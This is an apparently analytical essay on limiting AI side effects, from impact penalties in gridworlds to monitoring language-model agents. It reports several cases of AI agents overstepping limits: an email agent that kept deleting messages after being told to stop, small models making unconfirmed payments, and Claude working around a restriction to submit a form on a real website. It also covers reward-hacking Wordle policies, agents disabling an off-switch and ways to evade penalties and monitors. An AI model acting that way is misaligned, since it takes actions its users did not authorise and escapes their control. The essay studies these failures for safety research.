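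If designers need information about human values anyway, they could try to learn the whole reward function instead. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna replied that a separate impact term would still make the learned reward easier to interpret, because people could see which part is meant to limit the agent's impact.

A capable agent may also find a loophole by building a second machine and letting it acquire power, because attainable utility describes only what the agent itself can do. Naiff and Goel report that this can defeat penalties on gains in ability, but not penalties on losses. In the off-switch test, however, penalising only losses let the agent disable the switch. AUP penalises both, but its protection against power-seeking relies on the penalty on gains, which a second machine can evade.

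The amount of computation required was a fair objection to the first version of relative reachability, which compares every pair of states. The earlier room with twenty two-valued features, for example, has about a trillion such pairs. The SafeLife experiments remove much of this objection, since AUP took about 8 GPU-hours per run, compared with 6 for PPO. However, the experiments don't cover partly observed environments, and AUP needs an action that amounts to doing nothing.

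A penalty can also reduce performance. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents receive requests for favours, some of which would harm an absent team. The paper tests an explicit penalty for such harm, which is simpler than an attainability measure. The penalty reduced the rate of harm in those cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall (70.5%, down from 77.5%). Turner and colleagues warned in 2020 that competition could tempt developers to accept more side effects to improve performance. Changing the penalty's formula does not solve that problem, because developers still choose how heavily to weight the penalty.

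### Calibrating the penalty weight

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps AUP's comparison with a cautious action but changes two parts that are hard to use in practice. Any numerical score can replace the Q functions, such as a language model's rating of how suspicious an action looks. The method also adjusts the penalty weight during use, so nobody has to choose it in advance.

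At each step, the agent has several candidate actions, one of which is a cautious baseline. A group of overseers scores them all. The program chooses the action with the highest value of

U(a) − λ Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(baseline)|

where U is the agent's own score for the action and qᵢ is the score from overseer i. It then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, and updates the weight:

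new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

α is the rate of harm that the designer is willing to accept, and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. The weight stays level on average if one action in twenty is harmful.

Overman and Bayati prove that after n steps

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline. The proof is short. The total change in λ is η times (total loss − nα). But λ can't rise above λ̄ + η, because from λ̄ upwards the agent takes only the baseline action, which by assumption causes no loss. This limits the total loss, and dividing by n gives the bound. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses.

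The bound can be loose at first. With a target of 5%, λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, it allows an average loss of 16% after 100 steps and 5.1% after 10,000. The bound holds only if every action other than the baseline gets a different score than the baseline from at least one overseer, and someone observes the loss after each step. If the observations arrive up to D steps late, the bound grows by D/n.

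In the main experiment, a coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. The least thorough patch was the baseline, and the most thorough had a 50% chance of following a hidden instruction to include a security flaw. A weaker model was given each patch alongside four random files and scored it in ten calls.

| Method | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
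| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flawed patches stayed close to the target or below it. This shows that the controller works, but it is weak evidence about the overseers, because the program can meet any target by falling back on the baseline often enough. A better test is to compare the program with a random choice between "always the baseline" and "no penalty". That random mixture would solve about 13.5% of issues at a 5% rate of flawed patches, and about 18.5% at a 21% rate. Compared with the mixture, the overseers raised the share of issues solved by only about one percentage point, or two to four issues out of 300.

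The overseers seem to have helped more in a text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical actions such as stealing and deception. Without a penalty, the agent's violation rate was 21.5% and its score was 54.0. With α = 0.15, the rate was 12.7% and the score was 55.5, while a random mixture would score roughly 46. With α = 0.05, the rate was 6.2% and the score was 39.5, no better than a mixture. These are averages over ten runs of 100 steps, and the scores varied considerably between runs.

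The method controls an average rate, so Overman and Bayati don't recommend relying on it for very rare catastrophes. For side effects, the need to observe the loss is probably a bigger limitation. If a robot breaks vases and nobody records it, every step counts as harmless, and the program gradually lowers the penalty that might have protected the vases.

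## Telling harmful changes from harmless ones

Suppose a robot walks past a swimming pool and knocks a bucket of water into it. Probably nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but the spill is a loss if it was special water that the owner needed. The robot's visitation density is the same in both cases, and so is the set of states it can still reach. This example comes from Stuart Armstrong, and Krakovna mentioned it in the AXRP interview.

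The missing quantity is a cost c(s,a), which states how much people mind when the agent takes action a in state s. With it, the expected harm is another weighted sum:

harm = Σ μ(s,a) c(s,a), summed over all pairs of s and a

A designer can estimate μ from the agent's behaviour, but information about c has to come from people.

### Feedback on the agent's actions

The obvious way to get c is to ask. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, consider agents whose side effects come to light only after deployment. In their main example, an agent pushes a box across a room and dirties a rug. They compare several kinds of feedback:

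- A person gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen states and actions.
- A person approves or disapproves of randomly chosen actions.
- A person watches the agent, stops it when it does something unacceptable, and names a better action.
- A person demonstrates the task, and the agent assumes that its own policy does harm wherever it differs from the demonstration.
- The agent explores a simulator that returns penalties.

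A regression model then predicts penalties for situations that the feedback didn't cover.

The agent treats the penalty as a second objective, separate from the task reward, and may give up only a fixed amount of task return, called the *slack*, to reduce it. This avoids having to measure delay and a dirty rug on the same scale, but someone still has to decide how much delay is acceptable. In the earlier example of a vase on the shortest route, the detour lowers the return by about 0.125, so protecting the vase requires that much slack. Saisubramanian and colleagues calculate the minimum slack in the same way, by solving the task with and without the harmful actions and taking the difference in return.

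They tested the method on 15 × 15 grids, using simulated feedback. The two tasks were pushing the box and driving a car that splashes pedestrians if it goes through puddles too fast. Corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval, which rejects every harmful action, greatly reduced the harm after 500 samples. But strict approval did worse when every route crossed a rug, because it doesn't distinguish mild from severe damage. Demonstrations sometimes failed however many there were, because they contain no information about states the demonstrator never enters.

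All the methods got worse when the state didn't include the floor type. The agent then received approval for pushing the box on bare floor and disapproval for what looked like the same action on a rug, a contradiction that more feedback can't resolve.

Densities can help to decide which questions to ask. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, represent what a person expects of an agent as limits on occupancy, such as zero for a forbidden state and more than zero for a goal. Their program doesn't know these limits, so it works backwards from the reward function that the person wrote:

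1. It finds the optimal policies for that reward in the person's own model of the task, which may be wrong.
2. It lists every state that none of these policies visits as possibly forbidden, and every state that all of them visit as a possible goal.
3. It uses linear programming to look for a policy that, in the real environment, reaches all the possible goals and avoids all the possibly forbidden states.
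4. If there is no such policy, it asks the person about the states that cause the conflict, and tries again.

If the state description includes a broken vase, the list of possibly forbidden states would include it too, even if the person never imagined it. In tests on grids of up to 144 squares, the program asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average. A simplified version of an older method, which infers the intended reward and asks no questions, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. However, the program started with the person's mistaken model and always received correct answers.

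Mechergui and Sreedharan also show why it can be better to learn what people expect than to learn a reward. Suppose a person has confused two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Any reward that looks right to this person makes the agent press the wrong switch, but the person's expectation that the agent will end up in the safe state is still correct.

### Changing the room

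A person can also protect the rug by covering it. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this *environment shaping*. The person watches some of the agent's runs, estimates the harm, and picks the change with the largest value of

reduction in harm − cost of the change

The box-pushing test assigned a penalty of 0.2 per unit of area to using a protective sheet, 0.4 per unit to removing the rug, and 1 to moving a vase. After a change to the room, the agent planned again, and the person reversed the change if the agent could no longer do its task.

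Shaping can work even if the agent's state description omits the rug, because the agent needs no information about harm. In the tests, a simulated designer found a change that eliminated the side effects after seeing at most five runs, while learning from feedback failed in the same room. Shaping also works when a rug covers the whole floor and no policy could avoid it.

This remedy requires someone who notices the damage and controls the surroundings, so it is more realistic in a warehouse than on a public street. It may also have side effects, because a permanent change to the surroundings can obstruct other agents or later tasks.

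### What people have left in place

People have usually arranged a room to suit themselves before a robot arrives. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses the room's condition as evidence of what those people want. For example, an intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have been walking around it.

Suppose an owner who didn't care about the vase had a 50% chance of breaking it on each walk through the room, and an owner who cared would never break it. After five walks, the probability that the vase is still intact is 1/32 if the owner doesn't care and 1 if the owner does. If both kinds of owner were equally likely at first, seeing the vase intact raises the probability that the owner cares to 32/33, or about 97%.

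The algorithm applies this reasoning to all the features of a room at once. It looks for the reward weights θ that best explain the state s₀ in which the robot finds the room:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past, s₀ | θ), summed over all pasts that could have led to s₀

It assumes that people usually choose actions that are much better by their own reward, and choose almost at random between actions that are about equally good. The robot then maximises the inferred reward plus λ times the reward its designer specified.

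Shah and colleagues compared this with two general penalties in small gridworlds. One penalised any change in the room's features, and the other was relative reachability.

| Agent | Vase | Toy train | Apples | Batteries | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified reward only | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Penalty for changed features | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
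| Preferences inferred from the state | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

In the toy train room, a train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The agent penalized for changed features broke the train immediately, which kept the train in its original position. The inferred reward put no weight on the train's position but a negative weight on breaking it.

In the battery room, one side effect is desirable. The train stops unless someone gives it a new battery, but the specified reward is only for reaching a door. Both general penalties discouraged the robot from using up the battery. The inference method started from a room in which one of two batteries was gone and the train was running, so it inferred that the owner wanted the train to run, and the robot delivered the remaining battery.

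The method failed when the vase was far from any route the owner would have taken. An intact vase is then equally likely whether or not the owner cares about it, so it isn't evidence that they do. The robot broke this vase, while both general penalties protected it. When the method wasn't given the owner's starting position, it also accounted for routes past the vase, and the robot avoided it.

Assuming a longer past strengthens the evidence about the vase but weakens the evidence that the owner wants apples, since two apples in a basket after 100 steps suggest little interest in picking them. The method also can't infer a preference for things that people didn't bring about, such as oxygen in the atmosphere, which Shah and colleagues note is there in spite of human activity. It is hard to use outside gridworlds because it needs known transition probabilities and hand-written features.

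### The returns of other people

Most measures of what stays attainable count only the agent's own options. A robot that carries a key loses no options when a door locks behind it, but a person without a key may be stuck.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, therefore reward the agent for what others can still achieve. When the agent finishes in state s, it receives an extra reward of

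γ × α₂ × (expected return of the people who use the place next, starting from s)

A separate number, α₁, multiplies the agent's own reward. The two "caring coefficients" determine how much the agent sacrifices for others. The method needs a probability distribution over other people's value functions, which depend on both what those people want and what they can do.

In one test, an agent prepares food with peanuts in a shared kitchen. An agent that considers only its own task leaves the kitchen contaminated. One that preserves its own ability to cook later takes one step to clean it, but the next cook, who has a peanut allergy, still can't use it. The considerate agent takes two steps to disinfect it. In another test, a tall agent that imagines itself as the next cook may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook takes longer to get it.

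The extra reward also encourages the agent to do favours, such as preheating an oven for the next person. A designer who only wants to prevent harm can cap the extra reward at the return that others could have expected from the starting state.

The results depend on the coefficients, which set how much weight the agent gives to others' rewards. In one test, the agent could take a shortcut through a garden, but the owner lost 20 points of reward whenever someone walked through it. The agent took the shortcut when the owner's coefficient α was 0 and walked around the garden when α was 1. When α was 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which also forced a third agent to take a longer route. In a crafting game, some concern for the next agent was very useful and reduced the first agent's reward only slightly, but too much concern lowered the average reward of the two.

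Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong distribution over value functions can lead to harmful behaviour, and that different people's returns may not be on a common scale. An agent may also avoid finishing to escape a penalty at the end. Their setting is also simple, since the other agents act only after the first one has left and never react to it.

### Effects on beliefs

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective didn't specify. The agent can cause a false belief, leave someone not knowing where things are, or reveal a truth that causes harm.

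A density over physical states can't show a change in what someone believes. Suppose two robots move the dishes to another cupboard, and only one of them does it in front of the owner. The dishes are in the new cupboard for the same share of time in both cases, so the densities are equal. But the owner who didn't see the move still believes the dishes are in the old cupboard. The density may show a later consequence, such as the time this owner spends searching, but only if it covers the period after the robot has finished. A designer could in principle add beliefs to the state description, but in practice nobody can observe them directly.

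Klassen and colleagues adapt the considerate reward to people who see only part of their surroundings. The value of the final state now also depends on what the person has observed, because that determines what they will do next. In their kitchen tests, the person can't see into closed cupboards or watch the robot work. The table shows how much reward the person lost because of the robot.

| What the robot's reward takes into account | Dishes moved | Utensils moved | Dishes moved, person checks one cupboard | Wet floor | Expired food |
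|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the robot's own task | 7 | 0 | can't finish | 10 | 8 |
| The person's return, as if the person saw everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| The person's return, given what the person can see | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the wet-floor test, the shortest path goes over a warning sign. If the sign falls, the person assumes the floor is dry and slips. The robot that assumed full observability knocked the sign over, since a person who could see the water wouldn't need it. With the full method, the robot took two extra steps to go around the sign.

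The expired-food test is more troubling because the robot prevents illness by keeping the person ignorant. It closes a cupboard so that the person doesn't find the food and eat it, when throwing the food away or warning the person would be better. The method penalises beliefs only through the return they lead to, so it doesn't penalise a useful false belief. Klassen and colleagues note that penalising false beliefs directly would require an explicit model of what people believe. Their experiments used hand-written human policies, so they don't show how a robot would learn such a model.

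### Removing the incentive to interfere

For some parts of the world, designers may not want to specify a penalty. A company that recommends news articles shouldn't have to decide which political opinions its readers should hold. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of a state *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. They remove the agent's incentive to influence the delicate part.

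The designer draws a causal graph of how actions affect the reward, and cuts the paths that pass through the delicate part. The agent then evaluates each action by

the return if it takes the action, but the delicate part develops as it would have by default

The default can be the delicate part's present condition, a forecast of how it usually changes, or its course under a trusted policy.

In their first test, a long path to an ice-cream earns a reward of 1 because the ice-cream melts on the way. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent uses the short path. It also has no incentive to pull the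 person out.

Path-specific objectives wouldn't protect a vase that stands on the robot's shortest route. They prevent an agent from using something as a means to get reward, but the robot breaks the vase only as a by-product of taking that route. The return doesn't depend on the vase's condition, so there is no causal path from the vase to the reward for the method to remove.

Farquhar and colleagues found a similar limit in a simulated recommender system. Its reward was the number of clicks, and users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Treating their interests as delicate slowed this drift with little loss of accuracy but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not intended to influence it are unlikely to harm it. The researchers consider stability hard to prove,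 and say that experiments over more than one step generally can't determine the effects, although a simulator can calculate them. A designer still has to make a moral judgement about which parts are delicate, but doesn't have to say what condition they should be in.

### Whether value learning makes impact measures redundant

All of these methods use human judgement, which strengthens the earlier objection that designers could learn the whole reward function instead of using a general measure of side effects.

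In the AXRP interview, Krakovna described limiting side effects as a "minimalistic" form of value alignment. A rough rule about low impact may be easier to capture than everything people value, and an agent that follows it could avoid a catastrophe even if it doesn't do exactly what people want. A designer would still have to choose what the state description records, but could include vases and leave out air molecules without knowing how much delay is worth accepting to avoid breaking a vase.

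Krakovna also replies, more tentatively, that a separate impact term is easier to interpret. This is a good reason to keep the penalty for harm apart from the task reward, but the penalty doesn't have to be a general impact measure. Saisubramanian and colleagues use a separate penalty learned entirely from feedback.

Shah and colleagues' experiments give a stronger reason to keep a general measure. General penalties succeeded with the far-away vase, where preference inference had no evidence, although they blocked a change the owner wanted in the battery example, where inference succeeded. A learned reward is least reliable about things that never came up while people were providing evidence, and unforeseen side effects are often among them. A general measure can at least make the agent cautious about such effects, or prompt it to ask.

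That caution has a drawback, as the battery example shows, and it covers only changes that the measure can detect. Krakovna worried that an impact measure could create a false sense of security if it seemed to work and designers then left out other safeguards. This could happen with the allergic cook and the fallen warning sign, because a robot can preserve all its own options and still leave the next person worse off.

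## Side effects of language-model agents

Many agents are now language models that read files, send messages and run programs on a computer. They do this through *tools*, functions that a model calls by writing the function's name and arguments. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a side effect of one such agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing without approval. The agent started deleting emails and continued after Yue told it to stop. The same set-up had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox.

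### What a state is for such an agent

The state of an agent like this includes the files, emails, calendar entries, permissions and running programs it can affect. It also includes the text the model is working from, because the next action depends on it. Each tool call is a step, after which the agent visits the resulting state. In Yue's case, the software apparently dropped the rule about approval when it compressed a long history to fit the model's working memory. The compression changed the agent's state even though it left the inbox unchanged.

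Nobody can estimate a density over such detailed states. A folder of 1,000 files has about 10³⁰¹ combinations of kept and deleted files. The states also almost never recur, because every step adds text. Suppose we record two sets of 100 runs of the same agent, which words its emails slightly differently each time. The two sets of states hardly overlap, so the total variation distance between the estimated densities is close to 1. The distance would also be close to 1 if the second set came from an agent that wiped the disk. A classifier that estimates density ratios could learn to ignore the wording, but only with enough data to tell which differences matter.

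Researchers therefore use simpler measurements. They compare the system before and after a run, or they map each step to one of a few states and count the moves between them.

### Comparing the system before and after

In a before-and-after comparison, a program saves a copy of the system, lets the agent work, and lists every record that changed. It then removes from the list the changes that the task required. If a user asks an agent to cancel Tuesday's meeting and the agent also deletes another meeting with the same title, the extra deletion stays on the list.

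Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a check for side effects into EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, calendar, email and tasks. A program replays the agent's tool calls on a fresh copy of the starting state, and the agent fails the task if anything outside the goal has changed. They describe a similar check in AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine applications and tests the final database for unintended changes.

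The baseline here is the starting state, which works well if only the agent makes changes. In a real inbox, new emails arrive during the run and would count as side effects. A designer could instead use a second copy of the system, run without the agent, as the baseline, as SafeLife does, but can't copy the people who write the emails.

The final state also doesn't show whether the agent had permission. If it deletes the right meeting without asking, the calendar looks the same as if it had asked first. EffectWorld therefore checks the individual steps as well. Each tool has one of four labels:

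- *pure*, if it only computes something from its arguments;
- *read*, if it looks at records without changing them;
- *write*, if it makes a change that someone can correct later;
- *destructive*, if it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money.

Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the sender can't undo it once the recipients have read the message. The designer also declares which records each tool reads and writes, and whether repeating a call would duplicate its effect. A program can then check three rules without a human or model judge: the user must confirm every destructive call, the agent must not repeat a write that creates a duplicate, and the agent must read a record before changing it.

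Kovalenko and Redchych tested Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. In 498 office tasks, it made 94 destructive calls without confirmation, and it changed unrelated records in 10% of the tasks. They then trained versions of the model on correct office runs. They also tested these versions on 547 tasks in an online shop, whose tools never appeared in training.

| Version | Office tasks solved | Shop tasks solved | Unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds in the shop |
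|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained on correct runs | 99.2% | 82.6% | 24 |
| Same, with effect labels in the tool descriptions | 99.2% | 83.9% | 19 |
| Same, plus examples of declining when no tool fits | 99.0% | 73.9% | 64 |
| Further training on pairs of good and bad actions | 99.4% | 67.1% | 5 |

Training on correct runs raised success in the shop by eight percentage points but more than tripled the number of unconfirmed destructive calls. The trained models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks that involved buying an item. They also paid again when the user objected to the wording of the answer.

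The models seem to have learned to ask before using particular office tools, not before irreversible actions in general. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions reduced violations slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. Three other small models showed the same pattern, with unconfirmed calls going from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39. Larger models may generalise better, but they make related mistakes. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study in which frontier agents repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice.

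### Benchmark results

Several benchmarks count unwanted actions separately from completed tasks. ClawsBench (2026), which uses mock email, calendar and document services, found unsafe actions in 7–33% of runs, according to Kovalenko and Redchych. SmarterArticles reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of runs. These figures aren't comparable, since the benchmarks use different tasks and define unwanted actions differently.

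Rankings of models may not carry over from one benchmark to another either. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks and ran twelve models on four of them. They measured agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four random ones, and got 0.10. The four benchmarks cover harmful requests, instructions hidden in data, and agents that break rules to reach a goal. However, the comparison left out the category that includes accidental damage, such as overwriting a file during a legitimate task.

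Li and colleagues also found that many benchmarks measure only safety. An agent that does nothing would do well on these benchmarks, like the SafeLife agent that had the lowest side-effect score when it had barely explored the board.

### Counting moves between risk levels

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, replace the full state of the computer with three facts about the run so far:

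- the most sensitive data the agent has read (none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials);
- the most powerful kind of tool it has used (reading, writing files, running code or using the network);
- whether its actions are fully, partly or not at all reversible.

This gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 states, and twelve rules sort them into five risk levels. For example, an agent that has read credentials is at the "elevated" level. If it then makes an irreversible network request, it moves to "violated" and stays there. The values of the first two facts can never decrease, so the state retains some information about earlier steps.

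The researchers ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and programming tasks, for 357 runs averaging 8.3 steps. Fixed rules labelled 85% of the steps, and a smaller model labelled the rest. The researchers then counted how often the agent moved between levels in 285 of the runs.

| From | To safe | To mild | To elevated | To critical | To violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
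| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With only five levels, the flow equation can be solved by hand. If the agent starts at "safe" and γ = 0.9, the density of "safe" satisfies d = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.54 × d, so d is 0.19. The same method gives 0.17 for "mild", 0.16 for "elevated", 0.11 for "critical" and 0.37 for "violated". These values form a state visitation density for a language-model agent, but they describe risk levels and don't show what happened to any particular file.

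The table is only a rough model of the agent. The last three levels predict the next one with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for the current level alone, so the levels aren't quite Markov. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every agent left unsupervised will eventually commit a violation. This follows from their model, in which every level leads upwards and no state represents a finished task. They acknowledge that real agents finish and stop, so they focus on the probability of a violation within five steps.

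If this probability is above 85%, they call the level a *point of no return*. The results depend strongly on the type of task.

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Probability of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from "mild", 96.9% from "elevated" |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | below 5% |
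| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | below 5% |

Only the communication tasks have points of no return, and the labels may account for much of this. The labels record which tool the agent used but not what it sent, so an agent that reads a sensitive file and then emails a harmless summary still reaches "violated". In a task that requires an email, the supposed point of no return may just be where the agent is about to finish its job. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the labels may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks.

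They also built a monitor that looks up the probability for the current level and type of task, and raises an alarm if that probability is too high. In 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of the clean runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of the clean runs.

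However, using the type of task alone gives almost the same result as the monitor. Over all 357 runs, flagging every communication and data-handling task before it starts would catch 180 of 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of 171 clean runs (12%). The experiment therefore doesn't show that tracking the agent's movements adds much.

The choice of states also determines which side effects the method can detect. Under the twelve rules, an agent that irreversibly overwrites public files is still "safe", so it could wipe a company's public website without changing its risk level. The rules cover leaks and dangerous tools but not this kind of damage, just as a density of positions leaves out the vase.

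### Looking for rare runs

Averages over runs can hide rare disasters even when the states include them. If one run in 1,000 causes damage of 100 and the others cause none, the average damage is 0.1, but the average over the worst 1% of runs is 10. Overman and Bayati's adjustable penalty controls the overall rate of harm, whereas *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) limits a weighted average of the worst outcomes. All the steps of a run share one risk budget, so a risky step early on leaves less of it for later steps.

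To measure rare behaviour, a designer can use the fact that a language model assigns a probability to everything it might write. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, search for unsafe runs instead of waiting for one to turn up in a sample. Their program, BOA, builds a tree of possible continuations, a few words at a time, and carries out the tool calls in a test environment. It drops branches that are far less likely than typical text of the same length. The safety score is

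S = (total probability of the safe runs) / (total probability of all runs above the cutoff)

BOA found unsafe runs that the usual tests missed. Those tests use either the model's most likely output or a few samples. BOA's search needs access to the model's probabilities and a judge that can detect the harm, and it can't find an unsafe run whose probability is below the cutoff.

### When old logs no longer cover the agent

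Logs from an older version of an agent can't show the side effects of a new version that does things the logs don't contain. Roussel (2026), in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, asked whether this failure could be a sign of reward hacking.

In the word game Wordle, a player has six tries to guess a secret word. A green tile marks a correct letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a correct letter in the wrong place. Roussel used a model with half a billion parameters and a list of 156 words. The proxy reward gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones, while the true score rewarded solving the game quickly. A policy counted as hacking if it had a higher proxy reward and a lower true score than the starting model.

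Seven attempts to produce a hacking policy through reinforcement learning failed, so Roussel trained the model to imitate a scripted player that collected yellow tiles. Judged only by the share of games solved, the subtlest hacking policy looked better than the starting model (64.5% compared with 53.0%). But it took more guesses, and its true score was lower (0.207 compared with 0.245).

The logs consisted of 2,000 games by a trusted policy that picked a random word 15% of the time. To evaluate a new policy, Roussel reweighted whole games in the way described earlier. If w is the weight of a game, the *effective sample size*, as a share of the n logged games, is usually

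ESS = (Σw)² / (n Σw²)

The ESS is 1 if all the games have equal weight and 1/n if a single game has all the weight. Because of the random guesses, every word has a probability of at least about 0.15/156, or 0.001, in the logs. If the new policy picks a word with this minimum probability half the time, that guess multiplies the game's weight by about 520, and two such guesses multiply it by about 270,000. A few games then dominate the sum. A very low ESS therefore suggests that the new policy reaches positions that the logs rarely contain, but it doesn't prove this, as the earlier example of states arranged in a circle shows.

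| Policy | True score | ESS | Share of guesses that the trusted policy would almost never make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained like the trusted policy, with other settings | about the same | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Trained on the proxy without learning to hack | about the same | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Trained to play better | much higher | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Degraded by poor training examples | lower | 0.12 | 0.12 |
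| First thought to be hacking, later retracted | about the same | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Three hacking policies | lower | 0.00 | 0.15–0.16 |

All three hacking policies had an ESS of about zero, but the much better player's ESS was also below Roussel's threshold of 0.05. Lost coverage therefore shows that a policy has changed a lot, not that it has become worse. The last column distinguishes the better player from the hacking policies, because the better player mostly chose words that were also plausible under the trusted policy.

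The retracted policy is a reason to doubt this second signal. Its true score seemed to fall by 0.051 in the first test, but two retrainings from the same recipe, tested on the same secret words as the starting model, gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002. The policy collected more yellow tiles without lowering its true score, yet it chose unusual words as often as the degraded policy did. The signal seems to measure how unusual the guesses are, and most of the policies with unusual guesses in this experiment happened to be worse.

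Roussel also compared the subtlest hacking policy with a harmless one at a similar distance from the trusted policy. Roussel matched them by reducing the harmless policy's randomness until its weights varied about as much as the hacking policy's. The hacking policy looked more abnormal on four of six statistics, including ESS. But none of the six met the criterion for being specific to hacking, which was to follow the gap between proxy and true score clearly more closely than it followed distance from the trusted policy.

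The experiment used one small model, one flawed proxy and a single random seed for the estimates from logs, and all the hacking policies had learned from scripts. An office agent has far more than 156 actions and may take many more than six steps, so harmless changes would probably destroy coverage there too. Coarser states, such as the five risk levels, would make the logs overlap again but hide most of the detail. For now, I would use a low ESS only as a reason to test the new version directly.

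### What developers ask of their agents

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The October 2025 version lists controlling side effects as one way to limit the harm from mistakes in carrying out a task (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version in October 2026, organised around five values. One is harm minimisation, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

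This approach relies on the model's judgement in situations that its instructions don't address, which OpenAI says models need to handle. A capable model may well realise that nobody wants a vase broken or a folder deleted, even if the task doesn't mention it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Model Spec similar to the old one in practice, and objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases. A difficult case involving side effects might be an agent that has to delete old files to make room for the ones it needs.

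Stating a rule also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. EffectWorld's instructions required confirmation before any irreversible action, but the original Qwen model still made its 94 unconfirmed calls.

*Governance earns its keep when it stops a successful-looking task* (Neely, 2026) summarises Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions by its model Claude. When Claude couldn't finish an evaluation task as given, it sometimes worked around a restriction, and in one case it submitted a form on a real website. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it had proven its monitoring. Removing access prevents a whole class of damage without requiring a list of what could go wrong. However, evaluations without internet access can't measure how often the agent would submit such forms once it is back online.
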